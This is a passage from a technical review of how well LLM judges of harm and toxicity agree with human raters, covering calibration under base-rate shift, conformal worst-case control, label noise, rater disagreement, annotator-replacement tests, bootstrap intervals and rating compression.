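A map from ratings to probabilities can become inaccurate when the content changes, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose a rating correctly maps to a probability of 0.8 on a test set that is half harmful, so 80 of every 100 posts with that rating are harmful. On a platform where only 1% of posts are harmful, the ratio of harmful to harmless posts is 99 times lower. If the posts are otherwise similar, the ratio among posts with that rating falls from 80:20 to about 0.8:20, and the correct probability is about 4%. Hu's temperatures have this limitation because they come from a balanced test set. Content can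 also change how a judge uses its scale. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro marked law exam answers by language models more generously than answers by people.

Finally, a map that uses only the rating can't separate items that received the same rating.

### Controlling the worst responses

A platform may care less about the average label than about the few worst responses. If 90 of 100 responses have a toxicity of 0.02 and the other ten have 0.80, the mean is only about 0.10, but the average of the worst tenth is 0.80. This average of the worst cases is called the conditional value at risk, a measure from finance. Chen and colleagues developed a method that keeps it below a chosen target. Theirs is a conformal method, which means it uses labeled data to set a cut-off with a statistical guarantee.

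1. For each of a sample of prompts, generate many responses and have people rate them all.
2. For each possible cut-off, keep the responses with model ratings below it, and record the worst human label among them.
3. Average the worst tenth of these labels over the prompts, and add a margin for sampling error.
4. Choose the highest cut-off at which the result stays below the target, provided that it also does at every lower cut-off.

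When a user sends a new prompt, the system generates responses until one has a model rating below the cut-off. The worst tenth of responses then meets the target with 95% confidence, however poorly the model ratings match the human labels. If they match poorly, the cut-off has to be lower, so the system has to generate more responses before one passes. If only one response in 20 passes, it needs 20 attempts on average.

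Chen and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 prompts, with 40 responses to each from the 2023 model Llama 2 7B. They used 60% of the prompts to set the cut-off and the rest to check it. They set targets for the average toxicity of the worst half, quarter or tenth of responses, ranging from 0.15 to 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average stayed below the target in each case, and the number of attempts fell as the rank correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.57 to 0.78.

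The "human" labels in this test came from Detoxify, a toxicity classifier, rather than from people. The model ratings came from a copy of Detoxify that the researchers had retrained on a biased sample. The results therefore support the mathematics but don't show that the method is practical. With up to 32 responses kept for each of 6,000 prompts, a version with human raters could require them to rate 192,000 responses. The guarantee for the main version of the method also relies on a large-sample approximation. Two stricter versions avoid the approximation but need more attempts per prompt.

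Like the maps, the cut-off applies only to prompts from the same population as the labeled ones. Chen and colleagues suggest that, for prompts from that population, replacing each model rating with the lowest risk target at which the system would still accept the response would give the ratings a clearer meaning. They leave the theory of this score to future work.

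## Noise and disagreement in the human labels

The measures described so far count every gap between rating and label as the judge's error, but some of the gap comes from the human raters. Take the comment that five raters scored 10, 10, 20, 30 and 90 for harm. The rater who gave it 90 may have misread it, or may have a stricter standard of harm than the others. Or the comment may be ambiguous, and only that rater read it as a threat rather than a joke.

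How researchers should handle disagreement between raters depends on whether it comes from carelessness, a stricter standard, or an ambiguous comment. Averaging over more raters reduces the effect of careless errors, but it also hides a strict standard, which a platform may want to know about if many of its users share it. Averaging can't settle an ambiguous comment, because a score halfway between "joke" and "threat" is wrong on both readings.

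A single round of ratings usually isn't enough to distinguish these causes. If people score the same items again a few weeks later, their careless errors will change, but their standards will mostly stay the same. Ambiguity is easiest to detect if raters can mark every answer they find reasonable.

### How noise limits a correlation

Let $t$ be the average rating an item would get if everyone in some population rated it. The label $y$ that researchers actually have is $t$ plus an error $e$. If the error is unrelated to both $t$ and the model rating $x$, it adds nothing to the covariance between rating and label, but it does increase the spread of the labels:

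$$r_{xy} = \frac{\text{Cov}(x, y)}{s_x s_y} = \frac{\text{Cov}(x, t)}{s_x s_t} \cdot \frac{s_t}{s_y} = r_{xt}\sqrt{R}$$

Here $R = s_t^2 / s_y^2$ is the reliability of the labels, the share of their variance that comes from real differences between items. Researchers often estimate it with an ICC. Statisticians call the result Spearman's attenuation formula. Since $r_{xt}$ can't exceed 1, the observed correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{R}$ except by chance, and this limit is the noise ceiling. If a single rater's labels have a reliability of 0.30, even a judge that knew every $t$ exactly would only reach a correlation of 0.55. (If the judge's ratings also vary from run to run, their own reliability is a second factor under the square root.)

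Averaging $k$ raters leaves the variance of $t$ unchanged and divides the error variance by $k$, provided that the raters' errors are independent. With the variance of one rater's labels set to 1, $t$ contributes $R$ and the error contributes $1 - R$, so the reliability of the average is

$$R_k = \frac{R}{R + (1 - R)/k} = \frac{kR}{1 + (k - 1)R}$$

For eight raters with a reliability of 0.30 each, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a combined reliability of 2.4/3.1 = 0.77, which raises the ceiling to 0.88.

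The next table applies the formula to labels with a standard deviation of 30 for a single rater. The last column compares them with model ratings that have a standard deviation of 15.

| Raters per item | Reliability | Ceiling on $r$ | Standard deviation of the mean label | Spread ratio of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 30.0 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 21.9 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 18.7 | 0.80 |
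| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 16.6 | 0.90 |

Every row uses the same model ratings. The model seems to use half the human range when compared with single raters, but 90% of it when compared with the mean of 100 raters. A spread ratio, the CCC, or any other measure that includes the labels' variance therefore means little unless the paper reports how many people contributed to each label.

Label noise doesn't bias the calibration slope, because that slope depends only on the variance of the judge's ratings and their covariance with the labels. The response slope has the labels' variance in its denominator, so noise multiplies it by the labels' reliability. A judge that gave every item exactly $t$ would have a response slope of 0.30 against single raters and 0.77 against the mean of eight. Lyu and Thompson's curves predict the judge's score from a single worker's rating, so they would be too shallow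 even if the judges were perfect.

Adding raters doesn't correct errors that the raters share. If the instructions leave out the context that makes a comment threatening, all 100 people may rate it too low, and the labels will then be wrong even though their reliability is high.

### GPT-4 against 112 annotators

The DICES-350 dataset has enough raters to check these formulas. It contains 350 conversations between people and LaMDA, an early Google chatbot. The same 112 annotators judged every conversation on five criteria, such as harm and misinformation, and a "yes" on any of them counted as unsafe. In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) had GPT-4 analyse each conversation and rate it from 1 to 5. They compared its ratings with the share of annotators who found the conversation unsafe.

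GPT-4's ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.61 with the share of annotators who answered "unsafe". Because the annotators had given only yes/no answers, Movva and colleagues made the comparison fairer by also converting GPT-4's ratings to unsafe (3 or more) or safe (below 3), which lowered the correlation to 0.59. The median annotator's correlation with the average answer was 0.51, and GPT-4's correlation was higher than that of 81% of the annotators.

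Disagreement among the annotators explains almost none of GPT-4's shortfall from a perfect correlation. When Movva and colleagues split the annotators randomly into two halves, the halves' averages correlated at 0.95. By the Spearman-Brown formula, this implies a reliability of 0.25 for one annotator. At that reliability, a single annotator should correlate with the consensus at 0.50 and the average of three at 0.71, very close to the reported 0.51 and 0.72. The average of all 112 annotators has a reliability of 0.97, so a model could correlate with it at up to about 0.99.

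GPT-4 rated 27 conversations safe that most annotators found unsafe. In 17 of them, a user asked for medical, legal, financial or personal advice and the chatbot gave an innocuous reply. GPT-4 rated another 21 conversations unsafe that most annotators found safe. In 15 of those, the chatbot either made a biased remark that annotators didn't find harmful, such as a positive stereotype, or failed to object to a hateful remark by the user.

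### Beating one person at predicting the average

The 0.59 and the 0.51 measure only how close someone is to the average opinion, so they don't show that GPT-4 judged safety better than most people. An annotator who applied an unusual standard with perfect consistency would score badly. A single yes/no answer also contains little information about the average, whoever gives it.

Three annotators together scored 0.72, compared with 0.59 for GPT-4. By the Spearman-Brown formula, GPT-4's score matches that of about 1.6 annotators averaged together. Averaging more annotators would bring their score close to 1, but averaging more runs of GPT-4 would not correct its leniency about advice.

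Agreement with human labels could also mean predicting where people disagree. Movva and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 which of two racial groups had found a conversation more unsafe. GPT-4 could predict the overall average rating moderately well, but its answers about group differences had almost no correlation with the real differences between white annotators and Black, Asian, or Latinx annotators.

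### When disagreement isn't noise

Researchers sometimes report a correlation corrected for attenuation, the observed correlation divided by $\sqrt{R}$. If a judge correlates at 0.50 with single raters whose reliability $R$ is 0.30, the corrected value is 0.50/0.55 = 0.91. The correction can be very sensitive to the estimate of $R$. If $R$ were 0.20, the corrected value would be 1.12, above the maximum possible correlation of 1.

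A deeper objection is that the formula counts all disagreement between raters as noise. Suppose half of a population rates a joke about religion 80 for harm and the other half rates it 20, and everyone would give the same rating if asked again, so the disagreement doesn't come from careless errors. The formula still treats each person as 30 points away from a true score of 50, a rating that nobody gave, and a judge that rates the joke 50 gets full credit.

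The correction is reasonable if the goal is to predict the average of a large panel, since another large panel from the same population would also average about 50. It is misleading as evidence that the judge agrees with individual people. In the example above, 0.50 measures how well the judge matches one person, while 0.91 estimates how well it matches the population average. A paper that reports only the corrected value leaves out how much people differ.

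Disagreement can also come from ambiguous items. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, model a rating in three steps. A rater finds one or more answers reasonable, may make a mistake in identifying them, and then has to choose one because the form allows only one. If 50% of raters say that a comment is toxic, half the raters may be sure that it is and the other half sure that it isn't, or all of them may find both answers reasonable and choose at random. The forced choices look the same in both cases, and Guerdan and colleagues prove that, for a question like this, nobody can recover the underlying views from those choices alone. They propose letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option with clear instructions for using it.

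This matters for comparing judges because people and models may resolve doubt differently. If people tend to answer "no" when both answers seem reasonable and a judge tends to answer "yes", they will appear to disagree about comments they interpret the same way. In simulations, Guerdan and colleagues found that such differences often distorted the choice of judge more than careless errors in the human labels did. Careless errors affect the comparison for every judge, so they tend to change the ranking less.

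In these simulations, the decision to allow or suppress an item based on one rating differed from the decision based on the whole population in 30% of cases. Increasing the number of ratings per item from one to three improved the choice of judge more than any other change Guerdan and colleagues tested.

They then compared five models from 2024 or earlier on *Civil Comments*. The dataset has only forced choices, so they had to assume what share of the people who did not call a comment toxic would have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. When they assumed 20% or less, the usual method of counting matches with the majority label picked the best judge for moderation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 30%, the method still picked Sonnet, which made the same decision as people on 55% of comments, but the best judge was Mistral Small, which did so on 84%.

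The 34% depends on an assumption that nobody has checked by asking raters. Mistral Small's consistency with people rose from 6% to 100% as the assumed share went from 0 to 40%, as expected from a judge that flags almost everything. Mistral Small scored better on one of the alternative measures, the squared error on the share of raters who would accept each answer, even when the assumed share was 0% and it was by far the worse choice. The case study still shows that the best judge can depend on views that the labels don't record.

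### The alternative annotator test, step by step

The test that Nagl and colleagues used for law exams doesn't require a single correct label. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, designed it to decide whether a judge can replace a human annotator. It works as follows for numeric ratings:

1. Have at least three people rate a random sample of items, usually 50 to 100, and run the judge on the same items.
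2. Set one person aside. For each item, calculate the RMSE between the judge's rating and the remaining people's ratings. Do the same for the person set aside.
3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge is at least as close to the others as this person is, and the share on which this person is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both.
4. Subtract the allowance for the judge's lower cost, $\varepsilon$, from the person's share. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The judge wins if its share is significantly higher than what remains, according to a paired t-test.
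5. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several related tests (the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure).
6. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

To compare judges, Calderon and colleagues average each judge's share from step 3 over all the annotators. They call the result the average advantage probability, which estimates how often the judge does at least as well as a randomly chosen annotator.

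They also prove that the best possible judge under this measure gives every item the mean of all the human ratings. The comment rated 10, 10, 20, 30 and 90 has a mean of 32. Without the 30, the other four ratings average 32.5. A judge's rating of 32 is closer to that average than 30 is, so the judge wins. The overall mean always lies between the omitted rating and the mean of the others, so the judge wins or ties against everyone. It would have an advantage probability of 1 without ever giving a 90. The test therefore rewards a judge for being typical and doesn't establish that it can represent people with a minority view.

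Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models from 2024 on ten datasets. With the right prompt, at least one model passed on nine of the ten. The test showed a weakness on SummEval, where experts rate summaries. Mistral 7B had the highest advantage probability of the six models, 0.62, even though its Pearson correlation with people was only 0.12. GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 and an advantage probability of 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this partly to an uneven mix of ratings, and offer a variant of the test that adjusts for it.

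Safety data usually has a similar imbalance. A judge that rates everything harmless can tie or win on most items, and step 3 penalizes it as much for missing a bomb recipe as for losing narrowly on a mild insult.

When annotators disagree widely, the test becomes noisy and a good judge may fail it. A poor judge may also pass if the annotators are careless or unqualified. Calderon and colleagues therefore recommend always reporting how well the annotators agreed with each other.

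### Newer models on the same conversations

The alternative annotator test requires a record of who gave each rating, and each person has to rate many items. Crowdsourced datasets often don't meet these requirements. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) presents a version that compares panels instead. It takes three human ratings of each item, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether Krippendorff's alpha falls by more than 10% of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha.

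DICES-350 was one of the study's 20 datasets. Human panels had an alpha of 0.20, which set the allowed drop at about 0.08, so a judge had to keep alpha above roughly 0.12 with statistical confidence. When the models reasoned before answering, 10 of the 11 lowered agreement. Alpha was 0.14 with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the panel and 0.16 with GPT-5.6 Terra. Only Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model, raised alpha, to 0.22.

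The two studies measured different things, so these seemingly worse results don't necessarily mean the newer models did worse than GPT-4 did in 2024. Unlike a correlation, alpha directly penalizes a judge for flagging many more or many fewer conversations than people do. The newer models may have tracked the average opinion well but been too strict or too lenient.

When Omar and colleagues used the best prompt for each model, Gemma, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) passed the test on the whole pool of annotators. The researchers then repeated the test separately for 13 groups of annotators, defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

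Across all 20 datasets, judges using their best prompt passed in 95 of 201 cases. One image dataset had independently known correct labels, so the verdicts could be checked. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people on that dataset, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

Passing the test means little when human raters hardly agree. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, because the test's allowance grows with disagreement. Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 before running the test, a level DICES-350 barely reaches. For studies of disagreement, they also propose a stricter variant in which a judge fails if it makes the panel agree too much, since that would hide real differences between people.

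### Clearer rubrics and agreement among judges

In October 2026, Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether rewriting vague instructions would reduce disagreement among five current judges, three of them Claude models. They split each rubric into clauses and measured how often the judges disagreed about each one. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the clauses that caused the most disagreement, using examples and the judges' reasons but no human labels.

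On SummEval, alpha among the judges rose by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Their agreement with experts, measured by Kendall's tau, changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting the same number of other clauses barely affected agreement among the judges, so the choice of contested clauses mattered. On the two other datasets, which cover medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, neither kind of agreement clearly changed.

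Han and Kim's suggested explanation is that an unclear clause has several possible meanings, and an editor without human labels can't determine which one the annotators meant. The editor may pick a different meaning, and all the judges will then follow it. The same could happen to a platform that revises its definition of harassment until its judges agree.

Clearer rubrics could still help in some cases. The interval for SummEval is consistent with small changes in either direction, and Han and Kim did not test whether the two versions were equivalent. Opus 5.5 also belongs to the same family as three of the judges, which may have made its wording easier for them to interpret consistently. But agreement among models can't substitute for human labels, because it can rise substantially without a detectable gain in agreement with people.

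### Confidence intervals for items and raters

A correlation or bias from a validation study would change with different items or different raters. Researchers often estimate this uncertainty with a bootstrap. To resample items, they draw as many items as the study had, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the statistic on this sample, then repeat the whole process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval.

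Two details can change the interval considerably. To compare two judges or two prompts, researchers should use the same resample for both and record the difference, because both tend to do worse on difficult items. They should also keep related items together. SummEval contains many summaries of each article, so Han and Kim resampled whole articles 10,000 times. Their main comparison on that dataset covered 1,280 ratings per judge but only 20 articles.

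Resampling only items measures how much the result would vary if the same people rated other items, but not how much it would vary with different raters. Suppose five people each rate 400 items, and the judge's bias is its mean rating minus their mean label. If the differences between rating and label have a standard deviation of 20, sampling 400 items gives a standard error of 20/√400 = 1 point, and an interval of about ±2. But if people's average severity varies with a standard deviation of 10, choosing five of them adds a standard error of 10/√5 = 4.5 points. The full interval is about ±9, and rating 4,000 items instead of 400 would hardly narrow it.

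To include this uncertainty, researchers can also resample the raters and recalculate every label from the raters drawn. This keeps all of a strict rater's ratings together. The bootstrap by Omar and colleagues draws ratings separately for each item, so it can be used when nobody recorded who gave which rating, but it treats a strict rater's 200 ratings as if they were unrelated.

Resampling raters works poorly when there are only a few. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, compared an LLM judge with four trained raters. Four draws with replacement from four people include only 2.7 different people on average, so the resampled labels are noisier than the real ones and correlations with them tend to be too low. Reporting the judge's results against each rater separately is more informative in such a study.

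Even 112 raters can be too few to compare groups. Movva and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 agreed better with some of ten race and gender groups than with others. They shuffled the annotators' group labels 5,000 times to see how much the correlations would vary by chance. For a group the size of the Latinx women, 99% of the shuffled correlations fell between 0.44 and 0.64. All ten actual correlations fell within the ranges for their groups, so the study found no difference between groups but could not rule out a large one.

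## Telling compression from justified shrinkage

Judges often give ratings that vary less than the human labels. Sometimes this happens because the judge underuses the ends of the scale. But a judge that can only partly predict the labels should give a narrower range of ratings, because an extreme rating is right only when there is good reason to expect an extreme label.

Suppose a judge can tell only which of two groups a post belongs to. In the first group of ten posts, five have a human label of 90 and five have a label of 50. In the second group of ten, five have a label of 50 and five have a label of 10. The judge does best by rating every post in the first group 70 and every post in the second 30. It never gives a rating of 10 or 90, even though half of the posts have one of those labels. The labels have a standard deviation of 28.28, while the ratings have a standard deviation of 20.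 This narrowing is shrinkage, and stretching the ratings would make them less accurate.

### How narrow a calibrated rating should be

The amount of shrinkage that a judge's uncertainty justifies follows from the calibration slope, which is $r s_h / s_m$. A calibrated judge has a slope of 1, so

$$\frac{r\,s_h}{s_m} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{s_m}{s_h} = r.$$

A calibrated judge's spread ratio therefore equals its correlation with the labels. In the two-group example, both are 0.71. If the correlation is 0.6, the judge's ratings should vary 60% as much as the labels, and they should vary as much as the labels only if the correlation is perfect.

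Justified shrinkage can be large when the correlation is weak. In *Kling-Gupta linear regression*, Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) simulated a million outcomes that depended partly on a known quantity but mostly on random noise, so the known quantity and the outcomes correlated at only 0.29. The least-squares predictions had a variance of 0.36, compared with 4.36 for the outcomes, yet nobody could have made predictions with a lower average squared error from the same information.

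The result also holds when the relationship isn't a straight line. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) notes that for any calibrated prediction, the mean squared error is the mean square of the outcomes minus the mean square of the predictions. Calibrated predictions have the same mean as the outcomes, so the error is also the variance of the outcomes minus the variance of the predictions. In the example with two groups, every rating is off by 20 points, so the mean squared error is 400, which is the labels' variance of 800 minus the ratings' variance of 400. Mean squared error can't be negative, so the variance of calibrated ratings can't exceed that of the labels. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) proves the same limit for predictions after a recalibration step.

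Noise in the labels is one reason for a low correlation, but shrinkage would occur even if the labels had no noise. *Shrink Responsibly* (2026) compares estimates of school quality with the schools' true quality, not another noisy measurement. Each estimate is a weighted average of the school's own data and the overall mean. If the schools' own data get an average weight of 0.6, the variance of even ideal estimates is at most about 60% of the variance in true quality, provided that the schools with the most reliable data aren't also the most unusual ones.

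Compression is any narrowing beyond justified shrinkage. A judge compresses its ratings if its spread ratio is below $r$ or, equivalently, if its calibration slope is above 1.

### Three diagnostics and how they are related

Papers that look for compression use one of three numbers. The spread ratio $v$ compares standard deviations, the response slope predicts ratings from labels, and the calibration slope predicts labels from ratings. Both slopes have the covariance, $r s_m s_h$, in the numerator. The response slope divides it by the variance of the labels and the calibration slope divides it by the variance of the ratings:

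$$\text{response slope} = \frac{r s_m s_h}{s_h^2} = rv, \qquad \text{calibration slope} = \frac{r s_m s_h}{s_m^2} = \frac{r}{v}$$

Their product is $r^2$, so a reader who knows the correlation and any one of the three can work out the other two. For example, the compressed model's slopes of 0.25 and 4 multiply to 1.

A low response slope is the most common evidence for compression and the easiest to misread. The slope equals $rv$, so when the correlation is imperfect, it is below 1 unless the ratings are spread more widely than the labels. A judge whose ratings have the same spread as the human labels and a correlation of 0.6 with them has a slope of 0.6. A calibrated judge with the same correlation has a slope of $r^2$ = 0.36, even though it does not compress its ratings.

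Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, give the size of the apparent error. For items with label $y$, a least-squares prediction is off on average by

$$(r^2 - 1)(y - \bar{y}).$$

With a mean label of 50 and a correlation of 0.6, items labeled 90 get an average rating of 64.4 and items labeled 10 get 35.6. A plot of the average rating at each label would make the judge appear to overrate mild items and underrate severe ones, even though the items it rates 64.4 have labels that average 64.4.

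The same illusion can make human scores look compressed. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) compares a judge's scores for bias (prejudice) with human scores. It groups the human scores by the judge's score and describes them as "more compressed", because people scored higher than the judge at the low end and slightly lower at the high end. If the two sets of scores have the same spread and correlate at 0.6, regressing either set on the other gives a slope of 0.6. Whichever set is averaged within groups defined by the other will therefore look compressed.

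Nor is a response slope of 1 the ideal. The noisy model has one, but its spread ratio is 1.06, so its ratings are slightly too wide. (Lee and Chen call the response slope the "calibration slope".)

The calibration slope is the most direct test for compression, and noise in the labels doesn't bias it. Comparing $v$ with $r$ works equally well, because label noise reduces both by the same factor. Neither check is precise on a small sample. With 100 items and a correlation of 0.6, the 95% confidence interval around a calibration slope of 1 is about 0.73 to 1.27 by the usual formula. With a sample that small, it's easy to miss moderate compression or to report compression where there is none.

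### Three judges with the same correlation

Suppose three judges have no bias and all correlate with the labels at 0.6. The matched judge has the same spread as the labels, the calibrated judge has 60% of it, and the narrow judge has 25%. The labels have a variance of 1, so always giving the mean label would produce a squared error of 1 and a CCC of 0.

| Judge | Spread ratio | Response slope | Calibration slope | Squared error | CCC |
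|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Calibrated | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1.0 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Narrow | 0.25 | 0.15 | 2.4 | 0.76 | 0.28 |

Without bias, the squared error is $v^2 + 1 - 2rv$ and the CCC is $2rv/(1 + v^2)$. For the calibrated judge these are 0.36 + 1 − 0.72 = 0.64 and 0.72/1.36 = 0.53.

Squared error ranks the calibrated judge first and the matched judge last, behind even the narrow one, while the CCC ranks the matched judge first. All three sets of ratings contain the same information, because a linear map would turn any of them into any other. The rankings differ because the two measures apply different standards for how a judge should express that information.

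Squared error penalizes a spread that is either wider or narrower than justified. The scatter term from the earlier decomposition is 0.64 for all three judges. The matched judge's spread is 0.40 too wide, which adds 0.40² = 0.16, and the narrow judge's is 0.35 too narrow, which adds 0.12.

The CCC also rewards covariance, which grows as the ratings spread out. Pandit and Schuller (2019), in *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, write it as

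$$\text{CCC} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{\text{MSE}}{2\,\text{Cov}(x, y)}}.$$

The matched judge's squared error is a quarter higher than the calibrated judge's (0.80 versus 0.64), but its covariance is two thirds higher (0.60 versus 0.36), so the fraction is lower and the CCC is higher.

The argument for squared error is that it rewards a judge for giving the label it expects. *Maximum Agreement Linear Prediction via the Concordance Correlation Coefficient* (Kim, Luta and colleagues, 2023) shows that the least-squares prediction is a weighted average of the mean label and the rating that maximizes the CCC, with $r$ as the weight on the latter. If $r$ is 0.6, the mean label is 50 and the matched judge rates a post 80, the calibrated rating is 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. The judge should still give the 80 to maximize the CCC, but posts like this one have labels that average 68, so a moderator who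 took the 80 at face value would overestimate the harm by 12 points.

Matching the spread of the human labels adds more squared error as the correlation weakens. Tyralis and Papacharalampous show that when $r$ is below 0.5, matched ratings have a larger squared error than a constant rating. At $r$ = 0.4, the squared error is 1.2 for matched ratings and 0.84 for calibrated ones.

The argument for the CCC is that people sometimes need the whole set of ratings to stand in for the labels. Kim and colleagues use the example of converting readings from one eye scanner to the scale of a newer one. If the conversion pulled every reading toward the average, unusual eyes would look more normal on the converted scale than on the new scanner. Similarly, if a response's label is two standard deviations above the mean, the matched judge would on average rate it 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, the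 calibrated judge 0.72 and the narrow judge 0.30. The narrow judge still has a lower squared error than the matched one because such responses are rare, but they may be the ones researchers care about most.

If ratings must have the same mean and spread as the human labels, the matched judge is also the most accurate choice. *Agreement coefficients for continuous variables* (2026), a review, cites a 2022 result by Christensen that, among predictors that meet both conditions, the one with the highest CCC has the lowest squared error.

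Still, the CCC penalizes exaggerating the spread of the labels less than compressing it. For items labeled 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70, suppose one judge gives ratings of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and another gives 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. Both are off by 10, 5, 0, 5 and 10 points, so their squared errors are identical, but the CCC is 0.80 for the first judge and 0.92 for the second. Pandit and Schuller prove that these are the lowest and highest values possible for a squared error of that size. The difference is unjustified on a platform where overrating harm is as bad as underrating it.

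The choice between the two measures depends on how people use the ratings. A moderator who reads ratings one at a time needs them to be calibrated, while a researcher who wants to describe how harm varies across a dataset may need their spread to match that of the human labels. Neither measure is enough by itself to detect compression, since the calibrated judge also gets a lower CCC.

Lee and Chen argue for a third target, a response slope of 1. Their main example is brain age, where researchers predict people's ages from scans and then test whether a disease goes with an older-looking brain. If the disease is related to the prediction only through age, least-squares predictions multiply the association by $r^2$, which shrinks it to 36% of its true size at $r$ = 0.6. Stretching the ratings until the response slope is 1 removes this distortion, but it requires a spread ratio of 1/0.6 = 1.67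 and raises the squared error to 1.78. Such ratings may be useful for comparing groups, but they are badly exaggerated for single items.

### Midpoint or mean label

Justified shrinkage pulls ratings toward the mean label of the items in question. Compression can pull them toward any neutral value, and on a scale from 0 to 100 that is often 50. If $c$ is the neutral value and $k$ is the share of each label's distance from it that survives, then

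$$\text{rating} = c + k(\text{label} - c).$$

Averaging both sides and subtracting the mean label $\bar{y}$ gives the bias:

$$\text{bias} = (1 - k)(c - \bar{y})$$

The compressed model has $c$ = 50 and $k$ = 0.25. Its bias is zero on the five items in the running example. On ordinary chatbot traffic with a mean label of 15, its bias is 0.75 × 35 ≈ 26 points, and a harmless response with a label of 0 gets a rating of 37.5. Pulling the ratings toward 15 by the same factor would have caused no bias on this traffic.

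Researchers can't distinguish compression toward 50 from justified shrinkage toward the mean label on a test set whose mean label is 50. On other sets, they can find where the response line crosses the diagonal, which is at the intercept divided by 1 minus the slope. This point is the mean label for a calibrated judge, but 37.5/0.75 = 50 for the compressed model, whatever the mean label is. Researchers can't infer the cause from the crossing point, though, because a judge that shrinks its ratings toward 15 and then adds a constant can produce the same line as one that pulls them toward 50.

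Whether shrinkage is justified also depends on the population. Suppose a judge with $r$ = 0.6 is calibrated on a benchmark with a mean label of 50, so its response slope is 0.36. If it responds to each label in the same way on traffic with a mean label of 15, its ratings there will be too high by an average of 0.64 × 35, or about 22 points, because they still shrink toward 50. A judge with no information about a platform's traffic cannot avoid this bias.

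### Errors at the ends of the scale

On a bounded scale, an item with the lowest possible label can only get a rating that is correct or too high, so any uncertainty looks like a pull toward the middle.

A perfectly calibrated judge can have average ratings that look compressed at both ends of the scale. Suppose a judge rates two items at each of the labels 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. It rates one item in each pair 10 points too low and the other 10 points too high, except that it replaces −10 with 0 and 110 with 100. The items labeled 0 get an average rating of 5, and those labeled 100 get an average of 95. The judge is still perfectly calibrated because the items that get the same rating have labels that average to that rating. For example, the two items it rates 10 have labels of 0 and 20, and the one it rates 0 has a label of 0.

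A calibrated judge can give a 0 only to items whose labels are all 0, because any other label would raise the average label above 0. It should therefore rarely use the end points of the scale unless it is very good at recognizing extreme items.

One way to allow for the boundary is to compare the judge with another rater on the same scale. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5 with an image model trained on clock drawings, which clinicians score from 0 to 5 to screen for cognitive impairment. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings with a true score of 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 with a true score of 5. It made errors toward the center on 34.0% of the drawings, compared with 25.6% for the trained model. Its response slope was 0.049 lower than the trained model's (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.096).

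This difference is much smaller than the counts at the ends suggest, and it may not all be compression. GPT-5 was less accurate overall, with an MAE of 0.67 compared with 0.52, and a weaker correlation would lower its response slope even without any pull toward the middle. The sample also had about 100 drawings at each score, so the mean true score was 2.5, the midpoint of the scale.

GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings with a true score of 4, but to only 22 with a true score of 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model could distinguish the two groups but avoided the top score. The counts fit another explanation at least as well. If drawings with a true score of 4 were about as likely to get a 5 as drawings with a true score of 5, the model couldn't tell them apart, and giving more 5s would not have made it more accurate. It did distinguish some drawings at the bottom of the scale, where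 it gave a 0 to 34 with a true score of 0 and only two with a true score of 1. Grouping the drawings by GPT-5's rating and averaging the true scores in each group would show whether its ratings were narrower than its accuracy justified.

### Compression at one end and curved relationships

A judge can also compress one part of the scale and use the rest well. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges scoring response quality clustered their scores near the top, so ties were frequent. A judge of harm might separate mild items well but give all serious ones similar ratings.

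Suppose such a judge rates items A to E, which have labels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, as 10, 30, 50, 55 and 60. The calibration slope is 1 for the first three items and 4 for the last three. For all five it is 1.45, which looks like mild compression everywhere, although the judge is exactly right about A, B and C and 30 points too low on E. The result also depends on which items researchers include. With only mild items they would find no fault, while the judge would look as bad as the compressed model if all the items were serious.

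Exaggeration in one part of the scale can also offset compression in another, leaving a calibration slope of 1. The earlier judge whose ratings of 20, 50 and 80 went with average labels of 30, 30 and 90 had this slope, although it exaggerated differences in the lower half of the scale and compressed them in the upper half. Checking whether the spread ratio equals $r$ would not reveal these faults either, because the ratio equals $r$ exactly when the slope is 1.

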